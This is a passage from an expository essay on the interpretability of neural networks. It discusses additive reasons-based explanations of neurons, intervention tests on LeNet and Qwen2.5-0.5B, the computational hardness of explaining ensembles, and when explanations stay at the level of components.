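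A nonlinear step causes a more serious problem. In the three-head panel, the nine numbers the heads write add up to 6, and the answer is "yes". If all three heads write (1,1,0), the total is still 6, but the answer is "no". The heads' summed reasons vector is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. To get the right result, an analyst has to add the numbers for each premise separately, apply the threshold, and only then add the hidden units' vectors. Hornischer and Leitgeb recognise that weights and activation functions determine how earlier vectors produce later ones, but their rule for groups includes neither. The method can still describe any single neuron, since it reads the activations directly.

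Researchers tested the method by changing the neurons it picked out. In the image classifier LeNet, they selected the 20 neurons in a hidden layer that most strongly opposed the correct digit and pushed them in the opposite direction. The prediction changed every time for nine of the ten digits. Making the classifier predict a particular wrong digit was harder and succeeded about 60 per cent of the time for seven digits. In the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, they changed ten of the 896 numbers in the last layer and reversed 97.9 per cent of correct "positive" verdicts on film reviews and 98.6 per cent of correct "negative" ones.

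These results show that the chosen neurons can control the answer. They are weaker evidence that the network normally decides by adding reasons, because the new values were often extreme, such as the neuron's mean minus seven times its current activation. The changes to Qwen also came just before the final readout, so they did not test whether the sum remains a good guide after an MLP layer. Hornischer and Leitgeb leave open what theoretical guarantees of faithfulness their method could have.

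### The cost of explaining an ensemble

When an ensemble decides by majority vote, the rule of combination is known and each member's vote is easy to report, but explaining the decision in terms of the input can still be extremely hard. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) measures this difficulty by how fast computing time grows with the size of the problem. It covers five tasks, including checking whether certain input features guarantee the answer, finding the smallest change that would reverse it, and calculating Shapley values.

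Under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, all five tasks remain intractable even when the ensemble's members have a fixed maximum size, so the difficulty comes from combining the members.

Using fewer models in an ensemble makes explanations easier to compute only for some types of model. With linear models, two are enough to make it intractable to check whether a given set of features guarantees the ensemble's answer. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact target. Suppose one linear model votes "yes" if the chosen numbers total at least 100, and another votes "yes" if they total at most 100. Both vote "yes" only if the total is exactly 100, so deciding whether any choice of numbers makes them agree means solving the subset-sum problem.

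Decision trees differ because each tree sorts every input into one of its leaves, so *k* trees with *m* leaves each have at most *m*ᵏ combinations of leaves to check. The limit is a million combinations for three trees with 100 leaves each, but about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for 100 trees with three leaves each. For a fixed number of trees, four of the five tasks take only polynomial time, so Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. Combining several neural networks does not change the type of difficulty, because a single larger network can reproduce the whole ensemble.

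These worst-case results limit what we can learn by explaining an ensemble by its members, though they do not make such an explanation hard to give. For example, "two of the three models voted yes" correctly explains the majority decision, but it does not identify which changes to the input would reverse it.

### When an explanation is still about components

Adding a rule of combination to an explanation of components can turn it into an explanation of something else. A table of the network's results for all 2ⁿ sets of components lists every component, but an analyst with the table may still not know how the components interact. The panel's single trio term is more informative, although it belongs to the three heads jointly and gives none of them a share. It is still a component-level explanation, because it shows which heads are needed for the answer and what happens without them.

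The case is less clear when an alignment map mixes the neurons of a whole layer. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, maps that kept individual neurons separate generally gave the worst fit. But if a map that mixes neurons is linear, its variables can still be traced to components. In a transformer, the vector the map acts on is a sum of the components' outputs, so the value of any linear variable splits into one term per component, just as a logit does. An analyst can report, for example, that a variable has the value 2 because one head added 3 and another subtracted 1.

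In general, the output of a nonlinear map can't be split into a separate contribution from each component, because the map's value for a sum is not the sum of its values for the parts. An explanation that uses a nonlinear map might still predict the network's answers correctly, but it would no longer show what each component contributed.
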